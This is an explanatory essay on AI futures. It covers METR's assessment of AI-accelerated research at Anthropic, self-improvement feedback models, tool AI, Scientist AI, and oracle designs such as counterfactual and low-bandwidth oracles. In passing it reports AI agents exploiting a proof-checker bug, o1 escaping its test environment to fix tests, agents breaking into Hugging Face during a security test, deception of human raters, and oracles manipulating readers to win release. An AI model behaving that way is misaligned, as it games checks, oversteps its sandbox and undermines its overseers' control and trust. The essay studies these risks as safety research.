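The forum post *METR Time Horizons* also expected a slowdown, in 2026 or 2027. The length of task that AI could complete, measured in human working time, was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. The post attributed the faster growth partly to reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and expected the boost to fade once that training took up a sizable share of computing budgets.

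If scaling fails because money or electricity runs out, the result is closer to Lack of Resources. For Lack of Intelligence to occur, people would have to scale and search as far as they could and still miss a design that exists.

### AI that does AI research

The claim that narrow AI can't supply the missing ability is the most open to challenge of the four, because AI already does part of the work of AI research. The most detailed evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and its staff spent eleven weeks studying internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

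Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4. The acceleration is therefore likely, but "twice as fast" is a rough figure that applies only to Anthropic.

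METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI and was very unsure of that number. A faster increase in training compute was not the cause. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR didn't think they could explain why it had lasted. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps even more.)

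Readers can't check most of this reasoning, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster too. That worry is reasonable, but removing the evidence leaves the public relying on METR's judgement.

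Anthropic had been more cautious in August. Its public risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling due to AI as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued in November that Anthropic had crossed it. (Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.)

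Some other figures sound much more dramatic. Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, but its own models made the ratings. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees with access to Anthropic's best internal model said in interviews and informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and coarse questions, and noted that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

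Even an accurately reported twelvefold gain wouldn't make AI progress twelve times as fast. Linch (2026) points out in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that AI assistance speeds up research work but doesn't by itself provide more chips or data. Suppose half of a project's time goes on thinking and coding and half on waiting for experiments. If the thinking and coding become 12 times as fast, the project takes 54% of its former time, making it only about 1.8 times as fast. Nobody has shown that the real split is half and half, but the example shows how employees could report a twelvefold gain while the company's models improve at about twice the old rate.

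### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

A feedback loop can speed AI up without running away. Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that AI alone can keep going, with no growth in human staff or computing power. Their condition, in simplified form, is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

- the return to research, or how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster (about 1)
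- the increase in research effort from one extra point on the Epoch index (almost unknown)
- the number of index points from a given proportional gain in algorithms (about 6.5)

The loop sustains itself if each extra index point makes research at least 15% more productive (1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15). Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain from AI. The index had risen 16 points since early 2025, when the gain was close to zero. A factor of 4 over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is below the threshold.

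At 9% the three numbers multiply to about 0.56. In this model, a push that on its own would make algorithms 1% better leads to a further gain of 0.56%, then 0.32%, and so on, until the total levels off at about 2.3%. AI could therefore more than double the effect of human research and still depend on people to keep the process going. This is one way METR's doubling could be real without leading to an intelligence explosion.

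The calculation is fragile, as its makers admit. Engineers probably exaggerated the fourfold gain, and a twofold gain would mean only 4% per point. But AI has probably become more useful as it has become more capable. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last 8 points, the figure would be 19% per point, well above the threshold. Delays also matter. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the time between an improvement in AI and the resulting improvement in research, and allows for part of the benefit to be lost along the way.

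Sceptics can also point to work that AI doesn't do well. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) judged that progress on OpenAI's real research tasks was flat. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's view that AI by itself could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of model training. Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that AI will speed up work that is easy to check, such as making code run faster, long before it has the taste or vision to find a major breakthrough.

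A defender of Lack of Intelligence could argue from this that AI is an excellent assistant for ideas people already have, but that AGI needs an idea that neither people nor their assistants can find. METR's evidence mostly concerns well-specified tasks, so it doesn't refute this argument, though it does refute the simpler claim that narrow AI contributes little to AI research. METR also saw no significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress over the next year, whereas one would expect to see some close to an absolute barrier.

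Forecasters give the scenario a low probability. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median chance of 80% that most of its members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The remaining 20% covers not only Lack of Intelligence but also treaties, wars, shortages and disagreements about what AGI means. Jack Clark of Anthropic was far more confident of rapid progress, and gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI would be able to build its own successor unaided. His company is trying to build such an AI, so he knows more about the research than most forecasters but also has more reason to believe in it.

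### Seven frictions

Genewein and colleagues list seven things that could slow or stop AI. They were mainly thinking about the step from AGI to superintelligence, but most of the obstacles could also appear earlier. They support different scenarios:

| Friction | What might overcome it | Scenario that it mainly supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers run out of good training data | Simulations, and data that AI generates | Slow take-off AI |
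| Money, chips and energy can't grow fast enough | Income from AI, and greater efficiency | Lack of Resources |
| Neural networks turn out to be the wrong approach | A new approach, perhaps with AI's help | Lack of Intelligence, if nobody finds one |
| Research gets harder | Large numbers of AI researchers | Slow take-off AI |
| AI can't form new concepts from raw data | Learning by interaction, or groups of AIs | Bounded Intelligence AI |
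| Nobody can measure superhuman ability well enough to improve it | Tests that AI creates, or open-ended goals such as scientific progress | Bounded Intelligence AI |
| Governments or the public slow AI down | Economic and military competition | Successful Treaty or Regulation |

Only the failure of neural networks leads directly to Lack of Intelligence, and even then people would have to fail to find an alternative.

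The usual reply to the argument that research gets harder is that AI researchers are easy to copy. If AI could do a human researcher's job, little more than a year of growth in effective compute would provide an eighteenfold increase in researchers, like the one behind Moore's law. But the extra researchers would speed up only the thinking, not chemical reactions or clinical trials.

Measurement is a less familiar problem. An AI improves from feedback, so it learns the wrong thing from a faulty test. In one study that Genewein and colleagues describe, AI agents were supposed to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group, though some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. An AI company that relied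 on a checker like that would see scores rise without any real progress.

Copying also makes Bounded Intelligence AI less reassuring. Even if no machine ever exceeded an IQ of 180, a company could run a million copies at high speed and divide the work among them. Whether such a group would be superintelligent is an open question. For the scenario to stay "somewhat normal", the intelligence of groups would have to be limited too.

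### Plateaus and normal technology

The Plateau, the first scenario in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, assumes that more computing power brings sharply diminishing returns, AI agents remain bad at long and complicated tasks, businesses adopt AI slowly, and investors lose interest. Only the first two assumptions are about what AI can do.

In the story, progress has already levelled off by late 2026. METR's findings at Anthropic and the test results from September suggest otherwise. CFG was more accurate in showing its fictional companies struggle with AI systems that trick the software that grades them. The story runs only to 2029. In its happier ending, a huge training run disappoints, AI shares crash, and optimism cautiously returns during 2028. That describes a pause and gives no reason to expect that AGI will never come.

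Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's idea of AI as a "normal technology" (2025) allows for AI to keep advancing. Genewein and colleagues summarize it as the view that even AGI might have effects no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, at a pace that lets societies adapt without great disruption. Because this is a claim about effects, a high test score neither confirms nor refutes it, and it fits best with Slow take-off AI or Bounded Intelligence AI.

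The better evidence is a survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. These effects are small for a technology that can solve research-level mathematics. They fit the view that organisations change slowly, but three years is a short time, and executives may not foresee what the next models will do.

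Even if AI never got any smarter, it could still change the world a great deal, because tasks that only a few companies can afford today could become cheap enough for almost anyone. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

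### Risks

Lack of Intelligence is attractive mainly because it involves no superintelligence that could take over the world. Bounded Intelligence AI and Slow take-off AI are less reassuring because both include AGI.

Misuse remains a danger in all these scenarios. In Decentralised Mayhem, the Plateau's darker ending, hackers do their damage without AGI. Their modified AI often has only shallow insights, but there are so many attacks that they overwhelm retailers, logistics networks and local governments. The developer can't recall the model because copies are all over the internet.

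Accidents don't require superintelligence either. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, none of them superintelligent, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during what should have been an isolated security test. A narrow system can do a lot of harm if it is good at one dangerous thing and has access to the wrong computers.

Power could also become concentrated among those who control the chips, the data centres and the best models. In some futures where people withhold AGI, the means of preventing it are the threat. In Bussmann's Surveillance scenario, a world government records every keystroke and research meeting to stop AGI. It might succeed, but it could also use that much information about everyone for many other purposes.

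These futures also differ in how they could end. A treaty fails if one signatory cheats and nobody stops it. Lack of Intelligence would end with a single discovery, perhaps an accidental one, that nobody could undo. People who had relied on the barrier might have no laws or safety methods ready.

Planning for a plateau that doesn't come can be costly. Suppose that preparing for rapid progress costs a government £1 billion, and that being caught unprepared would cost £20 billion. Preparation is then worth paying for if the chance of rapid progress is above 5%, so even an official who is 90% sure of a plateau should prepare. Preparing for a danger that never arrives can also do harm, since strict limits on AI could delay new medicines. Some preparations, such as better defences against hacking, would be useful whether or not AI stalls.

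## Tool AI and AI that only predicts

Some researchers hope that an AI could be far more intelligent than people and still be safe, as long as it never tried to achieve anything. It would calculate, predict or explain, and people would decide what to do with the results. Because the machine would have no goals, nobody would have to find the right ones for it.

Five designs come close to this idea, each with its own reason to expect safety:

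| Design | What the AI does | Why it might be safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool AI | Calculates and displays options | A person decides whether to act |
| Self-Supervised Learning AI | Predicts missing parts of data | It never acquires goals |
| STEM AI | Works on scientific problems | It has learned nothing about people |
| Comprehensive AI Services | Performs many separate tasks | Each service has a limited task |
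| Scientist AI | Proposes explanations and gives probabilities | Training never rewards the effects of its answers |

The best-known case for tool AI is Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of a charity that worked on AI risk. In his account, tools and agents both calculate which action would score best on some measure, given the data they have. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool shows it to a person. For example, Google Maps compares routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can pick another, and nothing in the calculation favors tricking the driver. Karnofsky thought that nearly all software worked like this or easily could, and he expected the same of AGI. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can leave out the code that acts.

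*60+ Possible Futures* describes Self-Supervised Learning AI, which gets its abilities by filling gaps in data and can also create simulated worlds for people to play in. Its training is self-supervised because the answers come from the data itself, such as the hidden last word of a sentence that a model has to guess. The list also includes STEM AI, a superintelligence that learns only from papers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

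Comprehensive AI Services fits the family less neatly. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) imagined a growing collection of AI services that together could do almost everything, including developing new services. Some might be agents, but these would be products with limited tasks, and progress wouldn't depend on them. A health ministry might use one service to design a vaccine, another to plan the trials and another to order supplies, with no single system in charge of ending the disease.

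### A cheap way to end a disease

Suppose the ministry asks a planning tool for the cheapest way to get a disease down to zero cases within ten years. The tool finds three plans (all the numbers are invented):

| Plan | Cost | Cases after ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vaccinate everyone at risk | £6 billion | 0 |
| Wipe out the mosquitoes that spread it | £2 billion | 0 |
| Kill everyone who has it | £100 million | 0 |

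The tool recommends killing the patients because the ministry asked only about cost and cases. An official would notice this and rule out plans that kill people, which puts the mosquito plan first. But suppose losing the mosquitoes would also ruin the region's fisheries. The table doesn't include effects on fish, so the official might well approve the plan. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern, warns that a summary can omit the drawback people would care about most, and that people check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it.

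Bostrom went further in *Superintelligence*, arguing that software could cause a catastrophe even if nobody set out to build an agent. When a programmer defines success and leaves the software to search for a way to achieve it, a powerful search can turn up plans that no person would have thought of. The software may also plan the search itself. It might find that the surest way to finish is to acquire more computers first and eliminate anyone who could interrupt, and then act on that plan. Bostrom concluded that it might be better to build an agent openly, because programmers could then see more easily what it was aiming for.

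Karnofsky's separation of calculation from action answers part of this. Software that can only print a table can't buy computers, whatever its search finds. But this protection comes from containment, and it disappears once someone connects the tool to other systems. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book on AI risk, reports that OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. It could do that only because it could run commands. Containment also doesn't protect against a dangerous plan that people carry out themselves.

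*Tools want to become agents* adds a plan that puts the AI itself in charge. A good plan makes full use of the ministry's resources, which include a very capable AI. The next row of the table could be "Let this AI run the vaccination programme", with an estimated cost of £1 billion and zero cases. The estimate might be accurate, and an official might have sensible reasons to accept the plan, but doing so would turn the tool into an agent.

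How the tool chooses its words also matters. In an example from *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, a forum discussion, an AI looks for whatever report would end a patient's disease at the lowest cost. The report it finds is so horrifying that the patient kills himself, which ends the disease at no cost. One commenter treats this as typical of an agent, because a tool would work out its answer separately from how to present it. Similarly, Drexler says that software giving advice can rank plans by what would happen if people followed them, without ranking messages by what would happen if people read them. A monstrous plan might still rank first, but the software would not have chosen wording to disguise it.

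### Keeping AI ignorant of people

STEM AI supposedly can't deceive or manipulate people because it has never learned about them. This argument has some merit, since an AI that had read no novels, emails or news would probably be bad at flattery and blackmail. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) also lists narrow knowledge among the ways to make an AI less dangerous.

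But many scientific papers contain information about human psychology or deception. Medical researchers describe patients' fears, computer scientists study why users click on fraudulent links, and AI researchers describe how models deceive. Removing all such papers would remove much of medicine. A superintelligence could probably still infer a good deal about people from the rest, since in almost every paper some humans are trying to convince others.

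Deception can also arise without human examples. Bengio and colleagues think an AI could learn it from people or develop it through reinforcement learning. Suppose engineers reward a STEM AI for every design that passes their review. They catch obvious flaws but miss well-hidden ones, so the AI gets better at hiding flaws. It only needs to know which designs the engineers approve. According to Gwern, OpenAI had a related problem when it trained GPT-3 and GPT-4 on human ratings, because fluent but wrong answers easily fooled the raters. STEM AI would probably be less skilled at manipulation than other superintelligences, but that is a much weaker claim than Bussmann's.

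Limiting an AI's knowledge also has drawbacks. Without information about people, a system couldn't predict that they would object to a cure that left them blind. Drexler argues that broad knowledge can help an AI do a task safely, and that developers can limit the task without limiting the knowledge. STEM AI would also have the expertise in chemistry and biology that someone would need to make a weapon.

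### How Scientist AI would work

Scientist AI would know about people, but it would explain their behaviour rather than imitate it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the work on it. In 2024, Lu and colleagues presented an unrelated system, the AI Scientist, that carries out research projects itself.

The design Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 has two main parts. A world model generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to give probabilities for answers. Suppose a doctor asks whether a patient who takes a new drug will recover. One theory is that the drug works, which would make the chance of recovery 90%. Another is that the drug does nothing but some patients recover anyway, which would make the chance 40%. If the data make the theories 70% and 30% likely, the answer is 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.40, or 75%. A system that kept only the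 more likely theory would give 90%, which is overconfident.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in more detail, starting with the data. Software first rewrites most sources as records of who claimed what. If a manufacturer states that its drug works, for example, the software records that the manufacturer said so on a certain date. The model has to estimate separately the probability that the drug works. It can therefore learn that manufacturers praise their own drugs without learning to praise them itself. Direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as facts from the outset.

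A neural network called the Predictor then gives the probabilities. It can answer immediately or use an Explainer, which proposes intermediate statements for the Predictor to judge. A mathematician does something similar by sketching a proof before deciding whether a conjecture is likely to be true. People can also read the intermediate statements, which helps them find out where an answer came from.

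The design's main protection is that training never favours one effect of the Predictor's answers over another. A system rewarded whenever its forecasts of bank runs came true could learn to forecast runs publicly and often, because a forecast can frighten customers into withdrawing their money. The Predictor instead learns from a fixed set of data, and anything that happens after it answers can only become data for a later version. Bengio and colleagues call this "consequence-invariant" training. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers.

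Developers could also use the Predictor as a check on agents. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. If the Predictor estimates the chance of a serious failure at 0.1% without the patch and 2% with it, the patch raises the odds of failure about twentyfold, from 1:999 to 1:49. If the operators allow at most a fivefold rise, the system blocks the patch. Bengio and colleagues set their limit on the logarithm of the odds, which is equivalent.

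### What Bengio's group has shown

The 2026 paper contains a proof about safety, with conditions attached. Training could produce any of a huge number of Predictors, some of them dangerous. The proof says that

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any given level of training error, before training makes some Predictors more likely than others. *C* is the most by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that *C* is small because training never rewards harm. These arguments are plausible, but they are not measurements, and *C* in particular depends on how training works in practice.

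In July 2026 the design was still partly a specification. The paper lists what the source-rewriting software must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. Other parts build on existing work, including training methods whose single best solution is the correct set of probabilities, although getting close to that solution may take an enormous amount of computing. *AI Safety*, from September, proposes the Predictor as one component of a larger system that would also have independent checks and operational controls.

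The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data, deliberate misuse, or the safety of agents that people build around the Predictor. Another problem is that an AI trained on true answers may still be dishonest in unfamiliar situations. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes truthfulness (giving true answers) from honesty (giving the answers one believes). Bengio and colleagues accept that they have only partly solved the honesty problem, because a network could contain beliefs that never show up in the Explainer's statements.

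Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that people could also turn Scientist AI into an agent by asking it how to achieve a goal, taking the action it suggests, reporting what happened and asking again. A simple program could do much the same for the health ministry by generating a million plans and keeping the one that the Predictor rates best. If one plan in 10,000 is dangerous and the Predictor misses 1% of the dangerous ones, it will miss about one dangerous plan. That plan may well be rated best, because the rating leaves out its worst effect. Bostrom's worry about search therefore applies once someone combines a predictor with a program that tries out plans.

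### Why people turn tools into agents

Gwern argues that people will turn even safe tool AIs into agents, because agents are more useful and learn better. Travellers, for example, want to reach their destination, and directions are only a substitute for being taken there. Waiting for people also slows a system down. If human approval takes up half the time of every trade, speeding up the trading program can at most double the speed of trading. In advanced chess, where people play with the help of computers, players at first chose most of the moves themselves and later picked from the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

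Agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a model has to find a material's melting point, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within about one degree. Testing random temperatures would take a thousand or more tests. Always testing the middle of the remaining range takes only ten, because ten halvings reduce 1,000 degrees to about one. Acting can also help an AI surpass the people it learned from. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, reached professional level by predicting human moves and became superhuman by playing against itself.

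Gwern even doubts that Google Maps is a tool. Google presumably tests changes on its users and keeps the ones that increase traffic and advertising income. If so, the system as a whole has something to maximise, whatever its designers intended.

Karnofsky answered the point about learning by saying that a tool can recommend which data to collect, and that people can let it collect more by itself as it proves reliable in a particular field. A technician could easily run all ten melting-point tests, though not ten million. His answer was weaker on developers who build an agent to get ahead of rivals. He thought such a developer would probably ignore safety research anyway, so the remedy was security measures to stop them.

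Drexler disputes the economic argument. He thinks competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI, and that human oversight adds value to a design. This is convincing for the health ministry, which has to decide how much to spend and whose consent it needs, and loses little by taking a week, but not for a trading firm that loses money with every second of delay. Gwern's argument should therefore hold best for fast, repetitive work, and Drexler's for rare and important decisions. But an organisation that delegates all the fast work may have few people left who understand the important decisions.

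### What became of the predictors

Language models are the best test so far of AI that only predicts. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was trained to predict text and resembled Self-Supervised Learning AI in design, though it was far less capable. Developers then used reinforcement learning to train models to give answers that people liked, and later to carry out tasks. By early 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, the leading companies were concentrating on general agents.

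*Aren't AIs just tools?* says that developers build agents because agents make business sense and users want them. A shortage of training data could also push developers toward agents, since Genewein and colleagues suggest training AI on data from its own actions as one remedy.

YouTube had already made a similar change, replacing a system that predicted the next video with one that used reinforcement learning to account for the later effects of its recommendations. In a 2019 talk that Gwern quotes, the work's lead author called this YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years, and attributed it to the system's ability to "lead the users toward a different state" instead of recommending familiar content. Karnofsky hoped a tool would have no reason to lead users in this way.

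The record favours Gwern on incentives. Companies that had very good predictors chose to turn them into agents, though nothing about the predictors forced them to. Scientist AI might escape some of this pressure if companies used it to check their agents, because they wouldn't have to choose between the two. It would still need to be fast and accurate enough that companies didn't switch it off.

There is much less evidence about feasibility. Because developers changed course, nobody knows how capable a model would become if its makers spent as much on prediction alone as they now spend on agents. Language models are also a poor test of whether prediction is safe, because they learned by imitating people. Gwern thought the risk of a tool starting to plan like an agent was mostly theoretical until GPT-3 proved good at playing the part of an agent. A model that continues a bank robber's diary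 will write a robber's plan even if it has no goals of its own, and someone can connect its output to a computer that carries out the plan. *AI Safety* suggests that imitation of human drives could explain why some models break safety rules to protect other AIs.

Scientist AI would learn only that the robber wrote the diary, and would estimate separately whether the plan would work. Researchers could test whether this removes the imitated drives by training a Predictor and an ordinary language model on the same texts and comparing their behavior.

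## Oracle AI

An oracle is an AI that is permitted to affect the world only through its answers. Unlike a tool, it can have goals of its own, and unlike a genie, it is not allowed to carry out tasks. Suppose a city is worried about an old bridge. A tool calculates the load on each cable when an engineer runs it, but has no goals of its own. A genie ordered to make the bridge safe closes the road and buys steel. An oracle tells the city which cable will probably fail first and leaves the city to decide what to do.

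*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) uses "domain-specific oracle" for a program that answers questions in one field, such as a computer algebra system that solves equations for physicists. Most of the debate, however, is about superintelligent oracles. People would struggle to check the answers of a machine that understood far more than they did.

### Why an oracle might be safer

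Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined oracle AI in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). A free agent with slightly wrong goals can act on them at once, whereas an oracle has to go through a person, who can ignore the answer or get a second opinion. Developers might therefore be able to use an oracle before they know how to give an AI the right goals, and could even ask it to help with that problem.

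Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous, largely because of the people who talk to it. In a passage that Sarma and Hay quote, they warn that an advanced oracle "can literally offer us the world". Kind operators would be no safer than greedy ones, since the oracle could offer to end war or disease. It could also exploit rivalries within the organization that runs it.

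Sarma and Hay summarize several extra restrictions that researchers have proposed. Operators could lock the hardware away, run the oracle in a simulated world, allow only yes-or-no answers, or reset it after every question so that it can't carry a plan from one answer to the next. Under all of these restrictions, somebody still has to read the answers for the oracle to be useful.

### How answers become influence

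The central difficulty follows from three premises:

1. People act on an oracle's answers, so the answers change what happens.
2. The oracle's reward depends on what happens after people read them.
3. A capable system that maximizes its reward takes into account everything that affects it, including how readers react.

Such an oracle has a reason to choose answers for their effect on readers, and not only because they are true. Limiting it to answering questions narrows its influence but doesn't remove it.

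Genewein and colleagues point out that even an oracle whose only goal is to make fewer prediction errors in future, with no aim of escaping or taking over, has an incentive to make the future more predictable and to manipulate users into asking easier questions. For example, it would make fewer errors if a newspaper's readers lost interest in elections and asked about tomorrow's sunrise instead.

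How much an AI can influence people through text is partly an empirical question. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The experiments compared AI systems with ordinary people, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their own issues, did research beforehand, practised live for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at raising real donations for Save the Children.

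These experiments measured how well AI persuades when that is its task. They don't show that a question-answering system would start manipulating people unprompted, and donating to a well-known charity is a much smaller step than giving a dangerous machine internet access. Some anecdotal evidence on that larger step comes from informal games in which one person plays an oracle and tries to talk another into letting it out. The person playing the oracle has won surprisingly often.

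The source of the AI's advantage is more useful for designing an oracle. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute it to how quickly AI produces large amounts of information. After coaching, the human experts could tie with an AI limited to human speed and message lengths. Limiting how much an oracle can say might therefore make it much less persuasive, at least at present levels of ability.

### An oracle that earns nothing from its readers

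In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed two designs, one that changes what the oracle is rewarded for and one that limits what it can output. They assumed a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible outputs would lead people to release it, and release would bring it the highest possible reward. A design that is safe under these assumptions should also be safe for weaker machines.

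The counterfactual oracle gets a reward only when nobody reads its answer. It works as follows:

1. Someone asks for a quantity *F* that a machine will be able to look up later, such as a share price in three months.
2. The oracle gives an answer, *o*.
3. Usually, the operators switch the oracle off with a reward of zero, and only then read the answer.
4. Occasionally, and at random, the system hides the answer from everyone for good. An automatic scorer waits for the true value of *F*, compares it with *o* and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

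The reward is

*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

where *I* is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people see it. *S* is a proper scoring rule, which means that the oracle gets the best average score by giving the true expected value of *F*. One such rule is −(*F* − *o*)², the squared error with a minus sign.

Suppose a hospital asks how many flu patients it will admit next week, and the system hides 1% of answers. If nobody reads the forecast, there is a 60% chance of 100 patients and a 40% chance of 200, so the expected number is 140. The oracle could also say 10,000, in the hope that a panicking manager connects it to every computer in the building. Its average rewards are:

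| Answer | Average score when hidden | Average reward per question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | −4,000 | −40 |
| 140 | −2,400 | −24 |
| 200 | −6,000 | −60 |
| 10,000 | −97,222,000 | −972,220 |

The honest answer does best. The manager might panic on reading "10,000", but by then the oracle is off and its reward is fixed at zero. The oracle must answer before it knows whether anyone will read the answer, so it does best to answer as if nobody will. If the answer were less likely to be hidden, every number in the last column would shrink by the same factor, and 140 would still do best.

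The price is that few answers get a score. Out of 10,000 questions, about 100 produce a score, and for those 100 the hospital gets no answer. If the oracle needs 1,000 scored answers to become good at the job, the hospital has to ask about 100,000 questions, which takes nearly three years at 100 a day. Hiding 10% of the answers would cut this to about 100 days, but the hospital would lose one forecast in ten. (Scientist AI avoids this particular cost because it learns from a fixed set of data.)

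The hospital also can't ask another oracle the same question when the first oracle's forecast is hidden. If it did, the hidden forecast would be scored in a world where people had read the second oracle's forecast. The first oracle would then have to predict how people react to an oracle's forecast, which the design was supposed to prevent.

This design depends mostly on two assumptions. One is that the oracle can't fool the automatic scorer, which still receives the hidden answer. This is a lot to assume of a superintelligence, given that an agent at the simulated mathematics conference has already found a way to cheat an automatic proof checker. The other is that the oracle pursues its reward. If training accidentally gave it some other goal, such as staying switched on, it could have a reason to manipulate its readers even if doing so earned no reward.

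### Predictions that change what they predict

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the counterfactual design on 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees a forecast, the companies make profits of 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If the forecast is public, investors and customers react to it, and a company makes 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the profit the oracle predicted. A small neural network learned to forecast the profits using only the cases where its forecast was hidden.

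The network's error fell to zero in the hidden cases but not in the public ones, because it was predicting what would happen without its forecasts. If a company would have made 6 without a forecast, the network predicts 6, and the company then makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

An oracle rewarded for its public forecasts would learn to predict 10.5 for the same company. That forecast comes true exactly, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Judged by its record, this oracle looks better than the counterfactual one, but its forecast alone has raised the company's profit by 75%.

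Sometimes an oracle's forecast affects the outcome, so that any of several forecasts would come true. If a trusted oracle predicts that a town's petrol stations will run dry by Friday, drivers fill their tanks and the stations run dry. If it predicts plenty of petrol, drivers buy as usual and the supply lasts. Since both forecasts would be accurate, a reward for accuracy doesn't favor the one that people would want. It might even favor the shortage, if empty petrol stations are easier to predict than busy ones.

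In other cases no answer comes true. Suppose the police ask whether burglars will break into a warehouse tonight, and will send a patrol if and only if the oracle says yes. Burglars are coming, but they stay away if they see a patrol. If the oracle says yes, the patrol keeps the burglars away and the answer is false. If it says no, there is no patrol, so they break in and that answer is false too. A counterfactual oracle can say yes, meaning that there would be a burglary if nobody read the answer, and the police can then send a patrol. But if they forget what the answer means, they may decide after several quiet nights that the oracle is useless.

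### An oracle that can say very little

The low-bandwidth oracle does get rewards for answers that people read, but it has to choose each answer from a short list that its operators believe is safe. In the most extreme version it can only say yes or no. A bit is the amount of information in one choice between two equally likely answers, and ten bits are enough to pick one item from a list of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. With ten bits, an oracle can give:

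- a whole number from 0 to 1,023
- a probability to the nearest tenth of a percentage point
- one company, drug or research project from a list of 1,024
- any two letters of the alphabet (676 combinations), but not any three (17,576)

An essay of 1,000 words, each chosen freely from a 1,024-word vocabulary, would take 10,000 bits. It is hard to see how an oracle could persuade anyone to release it using only two letters.

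For a question about which share will do best over the next week, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest the reward

*R*(*o*) = (*N* − *r*) / (*N* − 1)

where *N* is the number of shares on the list and *r* is the rank that the chosen share achieves. With 1,024 shares, the best one earns the oracle 1, the worst earns 0, and the one in 100th place earns 924/1,023, or about 0.90. The oracle must care only about the reward for its current answer. If it cared about later rewards too, it could spread a dangerous message over many answers that each look harmless.

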